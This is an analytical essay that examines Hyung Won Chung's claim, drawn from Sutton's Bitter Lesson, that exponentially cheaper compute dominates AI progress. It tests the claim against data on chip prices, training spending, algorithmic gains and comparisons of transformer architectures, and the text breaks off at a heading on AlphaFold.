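# Hyung Won Chung's advice to find the dominant driving force in AI research

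## The advice and its source in Sutton's bitter lesson

While working at OpenAI, the AI researcher Hyung Won Chung advised other researchers to find the one force that does most to change the field, understand it, and choose research that benefits from it. He calls this the dominant driving force, meaning a cause of change strong enough that one can ignore the others when predicting the field's direction. He thinks that in AI this force is the exponentially falling price of computation. He concludes that researchers should prefer methods with fewer human assumptions built in, and train models more by rewarding outcomes than by showing them what to do. Much of his reasoning comes from Rich Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019).

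Chung set out the advice in two talks published in 2024. The first, "Shaping the Future of AI from the History of Transformer", covers the general method. It was a lecture for CS25, a Stanford seminar course on the transformer (the neural-network design behind most language models). The course schedule lists it for 11 April 2024, in a session Chung shared with a colleague, Jason Wei. The second, an MIT talk called "Don't teach. Incentivize.", is mostly about how to train models.

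Chung came to these ideas from engineering. After a PhD at MIT he joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where by his own account he worked on "whatever bottleneck stood in the way of further scaling". That included T5X, a system for training large models, and PaLM, a large language model that Google trained with it. At OpenAI he contributed to o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and to Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. In July 2025 Wired reported that he and Wei were leaving for Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025). ("Superalignment" appears to be a mistake for "superintelligence", the name of Meta's new team in Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta*.) His advice to bet on computing therefore comes from someone who has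 spent his career in places with enormous computing budgets.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, counted in arithmetic operations. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score better on some objective. For language models, the usual objective is next-token prediction, which means predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions and receives a reward that depends on the result. Structure means the assumptions that researchers build into a model or its training, also called inductive biases. For example, an engineer who gives a translation program one set of parameters for English and another for German is assuming that the two languages need separate treatment.

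### Three steps and a falling pen

In *Stanford CS25*, Chung says that so much comes out in AI every week that even experienced researchers can't keep up. Many respond by spending still more time on the newest work and ignoring older work, which they regard as obsolete. Chung instead advises studying the change itself, by comparing old work with new and asking what moved the field from one to the other.

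Chung's procedure is to identify the dominant driving force behind the change, understand it well, and project it forward to see where the field is heading. Any change has many causes, but Chung is willing to ignore most of them because he only wants to know the direction.

He illustrates this by dropping a pen. Two forces act on it as it falls. Gravity pulls it down, and the air resists with a drag that depends on how the pen tumbles. No neat formula covers the drag, and an engineer who wanted it would have to simulate the airflow on a computer. But the pen is heavy enough for gravity to swamp the air, so Chung ignores the air, and that completes the first step. The second is easy because Newtonian mechanics already provides a good model of gravity. The third is a line of algebra. A pen released from rest falls, in *t* seconds, a distance of

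d = ½gt²

where *g* is the acceleration that gravity produces, about 9.8 metres per second squared. After half a second the pen has fallen about 1.2 metres, roughly the distance from hand to floor. Leaving out the air costs little. For a ten-gram pen that falls flat, a rough estimate puts the error at three or four per cent, some four centimetres, and it is much smaller if the pen falls point first. Nobody who made this simplification would be wrong about which way the pen goes.

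Chung argues that prediction is hard in general because most situations have many dominant forces at once, and their interactions are too complex for anyone to work out. He draws difficulty as a curve that rises with the number of dominant forces, with the pen at the far left. He claims that AI research is much closer to the pen than it seems to the people doing it, because a single force, cheaper compute, governs most of it. By his figure, the same money buys ten times as much compute every five years.

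However, the number of forces alone doesn't determine how easy a system is to predict. Three stars that attract one another only by gravity are subject to a single force that physicists understand extremely well, yet their motion is generally chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting positions grows until the forecast is useless. One dominant force makes prediction easy only when the thing it acts on responds in a simple way, as a pen does. People in a research community watch the same trend, copy each other and change their plans when they hear a forecast, so it's not obvious that such a community belongs at the left of the chart.

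### Why a ten per cent hit rate might be enough

Chung also argues that predictions are worth making even if most turn out wrong. Suppose that studying the driving force raises someone's success rate in predicting a narrow scientific field from 1% to 10%. Out of a hundred predictions, ten would now be right, and one of those might outweigh everything else combined. Chung says he has seen this pattern in life generally, where a few correct predictions account for most of the results.

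The numbers are only illustrative, and he offers no track record in which the procedure multiplied anybody's accuracy by ten. Even if they are right, a lot depends on how much is lost on a wrong call. The argument is fine for an investor with a hundred small stakes, but a serious research bet can take a year or more, and few people get to make a hundred of them. If a researcher makes ten in a career, raising accuracy from 1% to 10% raises the chance of at least one correct call from roughly 10% to about 65%. But if only one correct call in ten is the enormous one, the chance of landing it in ten tries is still a little under 10%, even at the higher accuracy. So the argument seems considerably better for a big laboratory, or for the field as a whole, than for an individual student in the lecture hall.

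### What Sutton wrote

Chung's choice of dominant force comes from an essay that Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published on 13 March 2019. The essay argues that general methods that exploit growing compute end up beating methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin, a thesis people now call the bitter lesson. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of a unit of computation, a broader version of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). Sutton says researchers plan as if the compute available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get better results. But massively more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project lasts.

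Sutton supports this argument with four examples from the history of AI. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using knowledge of the game, but all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had in the 1997 chess program. Go programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

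The oldest case is speech recognition. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that did far more calculation. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate language processing, and deep learning later used even less human knowledge and more compute and data. In computer vision, early researchers looked for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed image features. Modern networks keep only convolution (sliding the same small pattern detector across the whole image) and certain kinds of invariance, and Sutton notes that they perform much better.

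The pattern he draws from these cases has four parts:

1. Researchers often try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is personally satisfying.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually arrives from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton thinks two methods, search and learning, can make use of more compute more or less without limit. He grants that using human knowledge need not conflict with using compute, but he thinks it does in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other, people become attached to their approach, and systems full of human knowledge grow complicated in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

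Sutton's four cases are suggestive evidence and not much more. He picked them knowing how they turned out, and he doesn't count the projects that used a lot of compute and failed. Four examples are also weak support for "always helps in the short term". He concedes more than readers tend to remember. In the speech passage, the payoff comes when massive compute became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so someone still had to work out how to use the compute. Convolution is also a structure that a person designed, so the vision case involved much less human knowledge, but still some.

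### What Chung changes

Chung calls Sutton's essay probably the most important piece of writing in AI. He restates it in what he notes is his own wording, saying that seventy years of AI research come down to developing ever more general methods with weaker modelling assumptions, and adding more data and compute.

Chung's one-sentence version is close to the original, but it leaves out search. Two of Sutton's four cases relied heavily on search, and the 1997 chess program used hardly any learning. A game-playing program can also use a great deal of its compute after training, when it chooses a move. Someone who learned the bitter lesson from Chung's version might think it is only about bigger training runs.

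Chung and Sutton also distrust human knowledge for different reasons, though both warn against building in "how we think we think". Chung's reason is that nobody knows how people think at a low level, so a researcher who models human thought is modelling something he doesn't understand. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are endlessly complicated, as are the spaces, objects and other agents that minds deal with, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such things. Great progress in neuroscience would weaken Chung's reason but hardly affect Sutton's, since a correct account of the mind could still be far too complicated to write in by hand.

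Chung differs from Sutton most in his practical advice to researchers. Sutton describes the human-knowledge approach as a mistake that the field keeps repeating, and in speech and games as a colossal waste of time. Chung is more forgiving. He says that obviously not everyone should go straight for the method with the least structure, because it may need far more compute than anybody has, and researchers can't wait indefinitely for that compute. In his view, there is a best amount of structure to add for a given level of compute, data and algorithms. Researchers should add that structure, remember that it is there only because compute is short, and remove it later.

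Chung thinks the field is very good at adding structure but neglects removing it. Sutton attributed the problem largely to psychology, because researchers find it satisfying to see their own ideas at work. Chung attributes it to publishing, because researchers can get a paper out of a clever addition but get little credit for removing one. Chung's diagnosis is more useful, since a conference or a laboratory can change what it rewards. It doesn't settle how to tell when to remove structure. Chung's answer is roughly "when there is more compute or a better algorithm", which is true at practically every moment.

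Sutton draws a lesson from seventy years of AI research. Chung also wants researchers to use that history to forecast what comes next, which is his most ambitious addition to the essay.

### How well the procedure forecasts

Chung warns his audience that the talk is strongly opinionated and that he isn't claiming to be correct. He says that cheaper compute is the dominant force but not the only one, and that he is after direction, not accuracy. These caveats are fair, but the last one fits poorly with his argument about the benefits, which involved a hundred separate calls, ten of them right. "Methods that use more compute will win" is one call, and Sutton's readers have already made it. To make the other ninety-nine, a researcher has to say which method will win, and he can't work that out from the direction alone.

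Recognizing the dominant driving force can save a researcher from some dead ends, but it isn't enough to know which method will work or when. A Go programmer who watched Kasparov lose in 1997 and accepted the bitter lesson then, twenty-two years before Sutton published it, would have been right that search at scale was going to win. But the kind of search that had worked in chess did badly at Go, and strong programs had to wait until other researchers had developed a different kind and combined it with neural networks. Similarly, researchers around 2018 all faced the same falling compute prices but pursued several different transformer designs, which Chung goes through in the lecture.

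The dominant force may also be clear only in hindsight. In Sutton's account, most computer chess experts misjudged what was driving their own field, and some still misjudged it after they had lost. Someone following Chung's first step may do no better. Chung's best reply is that falling compute prices are public and easy to plot, and that he knows of no other trend as strong or as long-lasting. This helps, but the chess researchers could see the price curve too. They misjudged how much it mattered compared with everything else, and a plot of one force can't settle that.

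The pen analogy makes the method look more exact than it is. Understanding the force on a falling pen means knowing an equation. For AI, Chung goes through the history of the transformer and asks which design choices have stopped being useful as compute grew. This is sensible, but it produces a set of case studies. The third step is even less exact. For the pen, it gives a trajectory, but for AI, the lecture ends by asking listeners which assumptions in their own work are still relevant and whether something more general could do the job at a larger scale. These are good questions to ask of a research plan, but they are not a forecast that later events could prove wrong.

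Also, the falling price of compute is a trend, not a physical law like gravity, which will pull on the pen next year exactly as it does now. The price falls because engineers keep finding improvements and customers keep paying for the factories, and neither is guaranteed to continue. A researcher who plans around the price is extrapolating, which is probably quite safe over the length of a PhD but much less so over a career.

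## Whether cheaper compute is the dominant force

Chung's figure of ten times the compute for the same money every five years comes from a chart of Sutton's that covers more than a century. The chart's scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, and Chung says the real curve rises faster than that. He warns researchers not to compete with this trend, because compute is getting cheaper faster than they are getting better at research.

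A tenfold increase in five years is a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.58, per year, so the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every 18 months. For cheaper compute to be the dominant force in AI, that rate has to hold up and the effect has to outweigh everything else that has been changing.

### What a dollar buys

Chung's rate holds up fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That compounds to a factor of about 7.3 over five years, a bit short of Chung's ten, but the 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year gives a range of 4.7 to 12.6, which includes his rate. A longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per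 dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, again close to 49% a year, while Chung's rate would have given a 63-fold increase.

Progress was uneven, though. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Someone who began a PhD in January 2023 and planned around Chung's figure would have seen little of the expected improvement in the first eighteen months.

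The measurement also uses purchase prices and the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, which real training runs don't reach. But it leaves out the extra operations chips can do with less precise numbers, which save labs money. Chung's rate looks slightly high for recent years but not wrong.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The word "dominant" is harder to defend. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones at any given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper chips supply a factor of 1.49, and the contributions multiply, so

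5 ≈ 1.49 × 3.4

and a factor of about 3.4 a year has to come from somewhere else. Most of it is money. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which fits well. With Chung's own 1.58 the remainder is still about 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors become sums, cheaper compute accounts for between a quarter and 30% of the growth. The periods don't match exactly, since the price series starts in 2023, but this hardly matters. To account for even half of the growth, performance per dollar would have had to rise 2.2-fold a year, far outside the confidence interval.

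Splitting the growth by physical cause gives a similar picture. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the chips in large training runs have become 1.41 times faster each year, the number of chips per run has grown by 1.69 times, and the runs have lengthened by 1.53 times. Faster chips again come to roughly a quarter of the total. (A chip's speed isn't its price, so this is a separate measurement that happens to land in the same place.)

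Frontier training compute has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2020. A lab that had kept its budget fixed and relied on falling prices would now have roughly 11 to 16 times its 2020 compute. At Chung's rate, it would need twenty years to get the ten-thousandfold increase that the leading labs got in about six.

Chung sums up the driving force as "exponentially cheaper compute and associated scaling up", which includes more than falling prices. Cheaper compute makes larger experiments affordable, some of them work, and the results attract more money. On this view, the increased spending is a consequence of the price trend and counts as part of the same force.

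This is a reasonable account of how the boom started, but it leaves cheaper compute as the smaller part of the force. The larger part, "associated scaling", depends on investors, customers and construction schedules, which Sutton's chart doesn't cover, and only a few organisations have it. A student with a constant budget gets the tenfold increase in compute every five years but none of the associated scaling, so the trend Chung tells students to exploit is much weaker than the one behind the models they read about.

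Chung's claim is stronger over longer periods, because spending can't keep growing at this rate. If a training run costs $100 million today and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it would cost about $28 trillion in ten years, close to the annual output of the US economy. Lengthening runs will stop helping even sooner. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027 and thinks longer ones make little economic sense, since a lab could do better by starting later with better chips and methods. If spending and run length level off while chips keep improving, falling prices will eventually be the main source of growth in training compute again. Cheaper compute may therefore well be the dominant force over a century, but a minor one over the six years that produced today's language models.

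### What buyers paid in 2026

The price of renting compute rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100, the Nvidia chip that many labs trained on in 2023 and 2024, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for rent without a contract had sold out. On Chung's trend, an ageing chip should lose more than a third of its value each year. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a still higher transaction price, though on a different index. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said customers were renewing leases on chips of that generation at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Kress has an interest in saying so, but the rental data also show prices rising.

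Even Anthropic, one of the biggest buyers of compute, paid extra for short-term contracts. In a securities filing, the company said that compute on these contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term contracts for an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Its compute costs, which include running models for customers as well as training them, rose to 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

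None of this overturns a hundred-year trend. A shortage can push rents up even while each new generation of chips does more computation per dollar. The shortage may also be temporary, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. But Epoch AI's price series ends in December 2025, so it covers none of the rise in rents.

The shortage also tests the reply about associated scaling. If labs were scaling up because compute was getting cheaper, higher rents should have made them hesitate. Anthropic has instead committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It evidently expects customers to pay for what the compute produces, and that expectation could prove wrong whatever happens to chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft,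 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, although Epoch AI doubts that financing will be the first thing to stop the growth.

### Better algorithms

Chung argued that researchers shouldn't compete with compute because it gets cheaper faster than they improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known figures for checking this. The paper uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model that separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a factor of 2.8 a year, and even the slow end of the interval, about 1.8 a year, is faster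 than Chung's figure of 1.58 for the falling cost of compute.

Taken at face value, this means algorithms improved faster than chips got cheaper. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in total compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did. That puts total compute first, algorithms second and falling prices third, which makes it hard to justify neglecting everything except falling prices.

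But the gains from algorithms may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible for those gains. They started from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they removed the main innovations of the period from a small modern model and measured how much less efficient each removal made it. Together, these innovations explained less than a factor of ten. Others, which they assessed from the literature, explained less than another factor of ten, leaving well over 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

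They found most of it by training transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads text one word at a time) with increasing amounts of compute. The transformer's advantage kept widening. Extrapolating this trend to the size of frontier models in 2023 brought the explained gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. That figure depends on the extrapolation, since nobody trained an LSTM at that size.

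This result considerably strengthens Chung's case. For small models, better methods produced a gain of less than 100-fold in eleven years, while compute at his rate would have become about 160 times cheaper (or 80 times, at the rate Epoch AI measured later). In that setting, he is roughly right about the relative contributions of researchers and chips. The largest algorithmic gain of the period also came from the kind of method he recommends, one that gets better as compute grows.

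Even if the benefit of the transformer depended on scale, that doesn't make compute the dominant force, because the benefit of scale depended equally on the transformer. A lab that had used the same compute on LSTMs would have got far less from it. When two causes multiply each other's effects, there's no good way to credit the result to just one of them. The scale also came mainly from spending more on compute, rather than from compute getting cheaper.

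The cost of using models has fallen faster still. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If chips improve by 49% a year, other causes account for the remaining factor of roughly 3 to 7, including better methods, smaller models and thinner profit margins.

### Running short of data

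Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a different problem in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet, whose text he compared to a fossil fuel. He predicted the end of the current form of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text.

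The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. The best way to use more compute is to increase both by similar proportions, so the text required grows roughly with the square root of compute. Ten thousand times the compute needs about a hundred times the text, and the internet hasn't grown that much since 2020.

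If the data runs out, cheaper compute loses much of its value unless someone finds another use for it, which is more or less what researchers did. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown describes OpenAI's reasoning models as a new dimension for scaling, because they use compute to work out an answer. The first of them, o1, worked for seconds, while current systems run for days or weeks. Reinforcement learning, which trains such models, gave compute a further use that doesn't need more human text. The effect shows in Epoch AI's index of capabilities, where the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

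Both men can cite this as support. Researchers found a new way to use more compute, as Chung would expect. But this required a new method, and Sutskever had only predicted the end of one way of using compute. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, with big computers. Someone who looked only at the price of compute in 2023 could have predicted that researchers would use more of it, but not that they would use it to let models think for longer.

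### Diminishing returns

Each further improvement in a language model also takes more compute than the last. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−κ), where *C* is compute and κ (kappa) is a small constant. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) uses κ = 0.063 as an illustration. With that value, ten times the compute removes only about 14% of the remaining loss, and removing half takes about 60,000 times as much. At Chung's rate, a lab on a fixed budget would wait 24 years to halve the remaining loss. With compute growing fivefold a year, as it does at the frontier, halving it takes about seven years.

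Lu concludes that progress can continue only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep doubling in efficiency. This partly supports Chung, because steady improvement under such a scaling law requires an input that grows exponentially, as compute per dollar does. But growth in compute per dollar by a factor of 1.58 a year removes only about 3% of the remaining loss annually, compared with 10% when compute grows at the frontier's pace. Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, however, and a small reduction may matter a great deal for a hard task.

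Sara Hooker, who used to run the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues more broadly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She points to small models that outperform much larger, older ones. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, which came out only a year earlier.

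Such comparisons weaken Chung's argument less than they seem to, because the number of parameters isn't the amount of compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold saving in a year is still more than three times what falling prices would have provided. It came from better data and training, and anyone who had neglected those in 2023 and relied on cheaper chips would have had to wait until about 2027 for the same saving.

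## Structure that helps now and limits later

Cheaper compute should affect a researcher's choice of method only if some methods make better use of it than others. Chung thinks that methods with less structure do. His argument has five steps:

1. Many researchers build guesses about how people think into their systems.
2. The guesses act as shortcuts, which improve results while compute is scarce.
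3. They also restrict what a model can learn, so they eventually cap its performance.
4. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so sooner or later the cap starts to matter.
5. Researchers should therefore remove the structure once they can afford to do without it.

The 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition is a good example. At the time, most of the field relied on hand-designed image features. Gundersen recounts in *A History of Large Language Models* that a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

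But AlexNet was a convolutional network. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *A Better Lesson* (2019), his reply to Sutton, that people chose convolution so that a network wouldn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture is the same as a cat on the right. Brooks argues that human ingenuity has moved into designing networks and collecting data, and that a fair account of what these systems require has to include it.

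Convolution also fits step 1 badly. It works because of a known fact about images, and it would work just as well if everyone were wrong about how people think. Step 1 gives a reason to distrust guesses about the mind, but much of the structure in AI systems comes from knowledge of the task.

Chung can accept most of what Brooks says, because he doesn't want researchers to remove all structure at once. He draws a chart of performance against compute. The method with the most structure starts out ahead but levels off, and a second method with less structure does badly at first but later overtakes it. A third method, with the least structure, starts to improve much later still. A dotted line marks the compute available today, where the second method is the best choice. As compute grows, the line moves right and the best choice shifts to methods with less structure.

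Chung also says that what is better in the long term "almost necessarily looks worse now". This may be true, but it doesn't help much in choosing a method, since most methods that look worse now really are worse.

The chart has no numbers on it. To see what it would take to add some, suppose that each method's loss falls with compute *C* as *aC*^(−α). The structured method has the smaller *a*, so it starts ahead, and the freer method has the larger α, so it improves faster. The curves cross at

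C* = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(α₂ − α₁))

where the subscript 2 marks the freer method. In practice the two values of α often differ by only a few thousandths, so the exponent is in the hundreds and a tiny measurement error moves the crossing a long way. A researcher could be right that a crossing is coming and still have little idea when.

### Two designs for a transformer

Chung's main example compares two kinds of transformer. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using attention, which mixes in information from other tokens.

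The original 2017 design, the encoder-decoder, has two stacks of layers. To translate "That is good" into German, the encoder reads the English sentence. The decoder then writes "Das ist gut" one token at a time, looking back at what it has already written and across at the encoder's output. A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-3, has a single stack. It treats the English and the German as one continuous sequence and predicts each token from the ones before it. Chung argues that only four differences separate the designs:

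| | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
|---|---|---|
| How the output looks at the input | A separate mechanism, cross-attention | The same self-attention that does everything else |
| Parameters | One set for the input, another for the output | One set for both |
| What the output sees of the input | The encoder's final layer | The same layer it is in |
| Attention within the input | Two-way, so each token sees all the others | Usually one-way, so each token sees only earlier ones |

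**Cross-attention** is a separate mechanism that linked the decoder to the sentence it was translating. Chung thinks ordinary self-attention can do the same job, since the two use parameters of the same shape. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by merging the two mechanisms in an encoder-decoder model. The average score fell only from 47.8 to 47.5, so Chung seems to be right here.

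**Separate parameters** made sense when translation was the main task. A modern language model learns facts from texts in many languages and should combine them, so Chung finds the separation unnatural.

Chung once saw added structure apparently help. In 2022, he and his colleagues at Google fine-tuned two kinds of model on 1,832 academic tasks. They spent 99% of their time on PaLM, a decoder-only model, and about three days on T5, an encoder-decoder, yet T5 improved much more. Chung's hypothesis is that T5's architecture happened to suit these tasks. An encoder-decoder assumes that inputs and outputs are different, and academic tasks have long inputs and short answers because long answers are hard to grade. He thinks this advantage has gone, because users now want long answers and each answer in a chat becomes part of the next input.

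T5's large improvement may owe more to how it was trained, mostly by filling in gaps in text, than to its separate parameters. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), Wang, Roberts, Chung and colleagues trained decoder-only models with 4.8 billion parameters and encoder-decoders with 11 billion, which take about the same compute. They tested the models on tasks without giving examples, before and after fine-tuning on many other tasks. Halfway through training, an encoder-decoder trained to fill in gaps scored 34.6% before fine-tuning, barely above chance, and 49.0% after. An encoder-decoder trained to continue a text rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%.

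With full training, the gap-filling encoder-decoder was the best model after fine-tuning. On one of the two test suites it scored 60.6%, compared with 51.4% for the standard decoder-only model. The decoder-only model had been ahead before fine-tuning, so the ranking depended on that step.

The encoder's final layer gives the decoder a fully processed version of the input. Chung worries that this layer could be a bottleneck, since early and late layers hold different kinds of information. In an image network, for instance, early layers detect edges and late ones detect things like a cat's face. He saw no harm in models with 24 encoder layers, but he is concerned about models with ten or a thousand times as many.

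**Two-way attention** was very useful in 2018, when Chung recalls it adding about 20 points on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. He thinks scale has since mostly solved the problem, because he and his colleagues saw little difference between models fine-tuned with two-way and one-way attention. He calls this evidence "highly anecdotal".

He also makes an engineering argument for one-way attention. A new message can't change how the model represents earlier ones, so a chat system can store those representations and reuse them. With two-way attention, a new message can change them, so the system has to encode the whole conversation again. Over twenty exchanges of equal length, it would process 210 exchanges' worth of text instead of 20.

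This is a serious practical advantage, but it is an argument only against two-way attention. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that keep two stacks but use one-way attention, and they can reuse stored work as usual. The largest had only 100 million parameters. Its loss was about 0.2 higher than a decoder-only model's, while an ordinary encoder-decoder's was about 0.7 higher.

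The engineering argument is also open to an objection from Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Decoder-only models are easy to serve and learn from every token they read in training, whereas the gap-filling models in Wang and colleagues' setup learned from only about 18%. Perhaps decoder-only models won because of these conveniences and would have won with more structure too.

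Chung could answer that benefiting from cheap compute requires methods that run well on whichever machines are cheap. That is sensible advice, but it is different from advice to remove structure.

### Whether less structure scales better

Chung also co-wrote two broader studies of transformer designs. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and tested them in encoder-decoder models of about 223 million parameters, on translation and on language tasks after fine-tuning. Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase.

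A recent update, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It compared 19 newer designs with a baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, and one of those two designs failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other, a small change to how attention weights are calculated, gained 0.9 percentage points.

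These results support Chung's complaint about publishing, since researchers evidently published additions that did little. But they fit poorly with step 2 of his argument. On the chart, extra structure helps at first and hurts later, whereas most of these additions never helped, at least outside the settings where their inventors tested them.

Testing Chung's chart requires evidence from several scales. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain transformer improved fastest with compute, although it often wasn't the best at a given size. The results for one rival, the Evolved Transformer, largely match the chart. On SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, it scored 66.2 to the plain transformer's 65.3 at the second-smallest size, but 78.3 to 81.5 at the largest.

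But simplicity alone didn't make a model scale well. The MLP-Mixer replaces attention in the encoder with a simpler way of mixing tokens, and its score on GLUE, another such benchmark, fell from 65.4 for the smallest version to 57.3 for the largest. Most of the ten models were encoder-decoders, so the study provides little evidence about Chung's main example.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested that example in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, using models of 150 million to 8 billion parameters trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. As in the chart, the encoder-decoder was slightly ahead on small compute budgets and the decoder-only model was ahead on larger ones. However, the gap was modest and narrowed as compute grew further, whereas in the chart it widens.

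Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder scored 20.0 on tasks without examples, against 31.1 for the decoder-only model. After fine-tuning, it scored slightly higher than the decoder-only model, 59.7 to 58.3. The best result, 63.0, came from a decoder-only model with two-way attention over its input. Two-way attention added 3.8 points at the smallest size and 4.8 at the largest, so these results show no sign that scale makes it unnecessary. Chung may still be right about much larger models.

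BERT, an encoder-only model from 2018, supports Chung's argument better. Its designers gave up on generating text, which made the benchmarks of the time much easier, but Chung thinks this wasn't useful in the long run. *UltraBERT* (2026) compares a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder with a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder on six benchmarks. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the encoder stops benefiting from more training text while the decoder keeps improving. This is the plateau Chung describes, although the two models differ in more than architecture.

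The encoder-decoder has done well in diffusion language models, which fill in several missing tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to compare designs at equal compute. With blocks of 32 tokens, the encoder-decoder used 7.8 times as much compute as an ordinary language model needs for the same loss. The decoder-only version used 9.6 times as much, partly because it runs two copies of the text, one clean and one with gaps, through the whole network.

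This looks like a counterexample to Chung, but the decoder-only version improves slightly faster. Putting the fitted values into the formula above gives

C* = (55.54/47.79)^(1/(0.0654 − 0.0624)) ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations

which is about sixty times the largest budget used in the fit. An error of 0.0001 in one exponent would move the crossing to about 10²¹ or 3 × 10²². The result is therefore compatible with Chung's chart, but it is weak evidence for it.

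### AlphaFold and the supply of data

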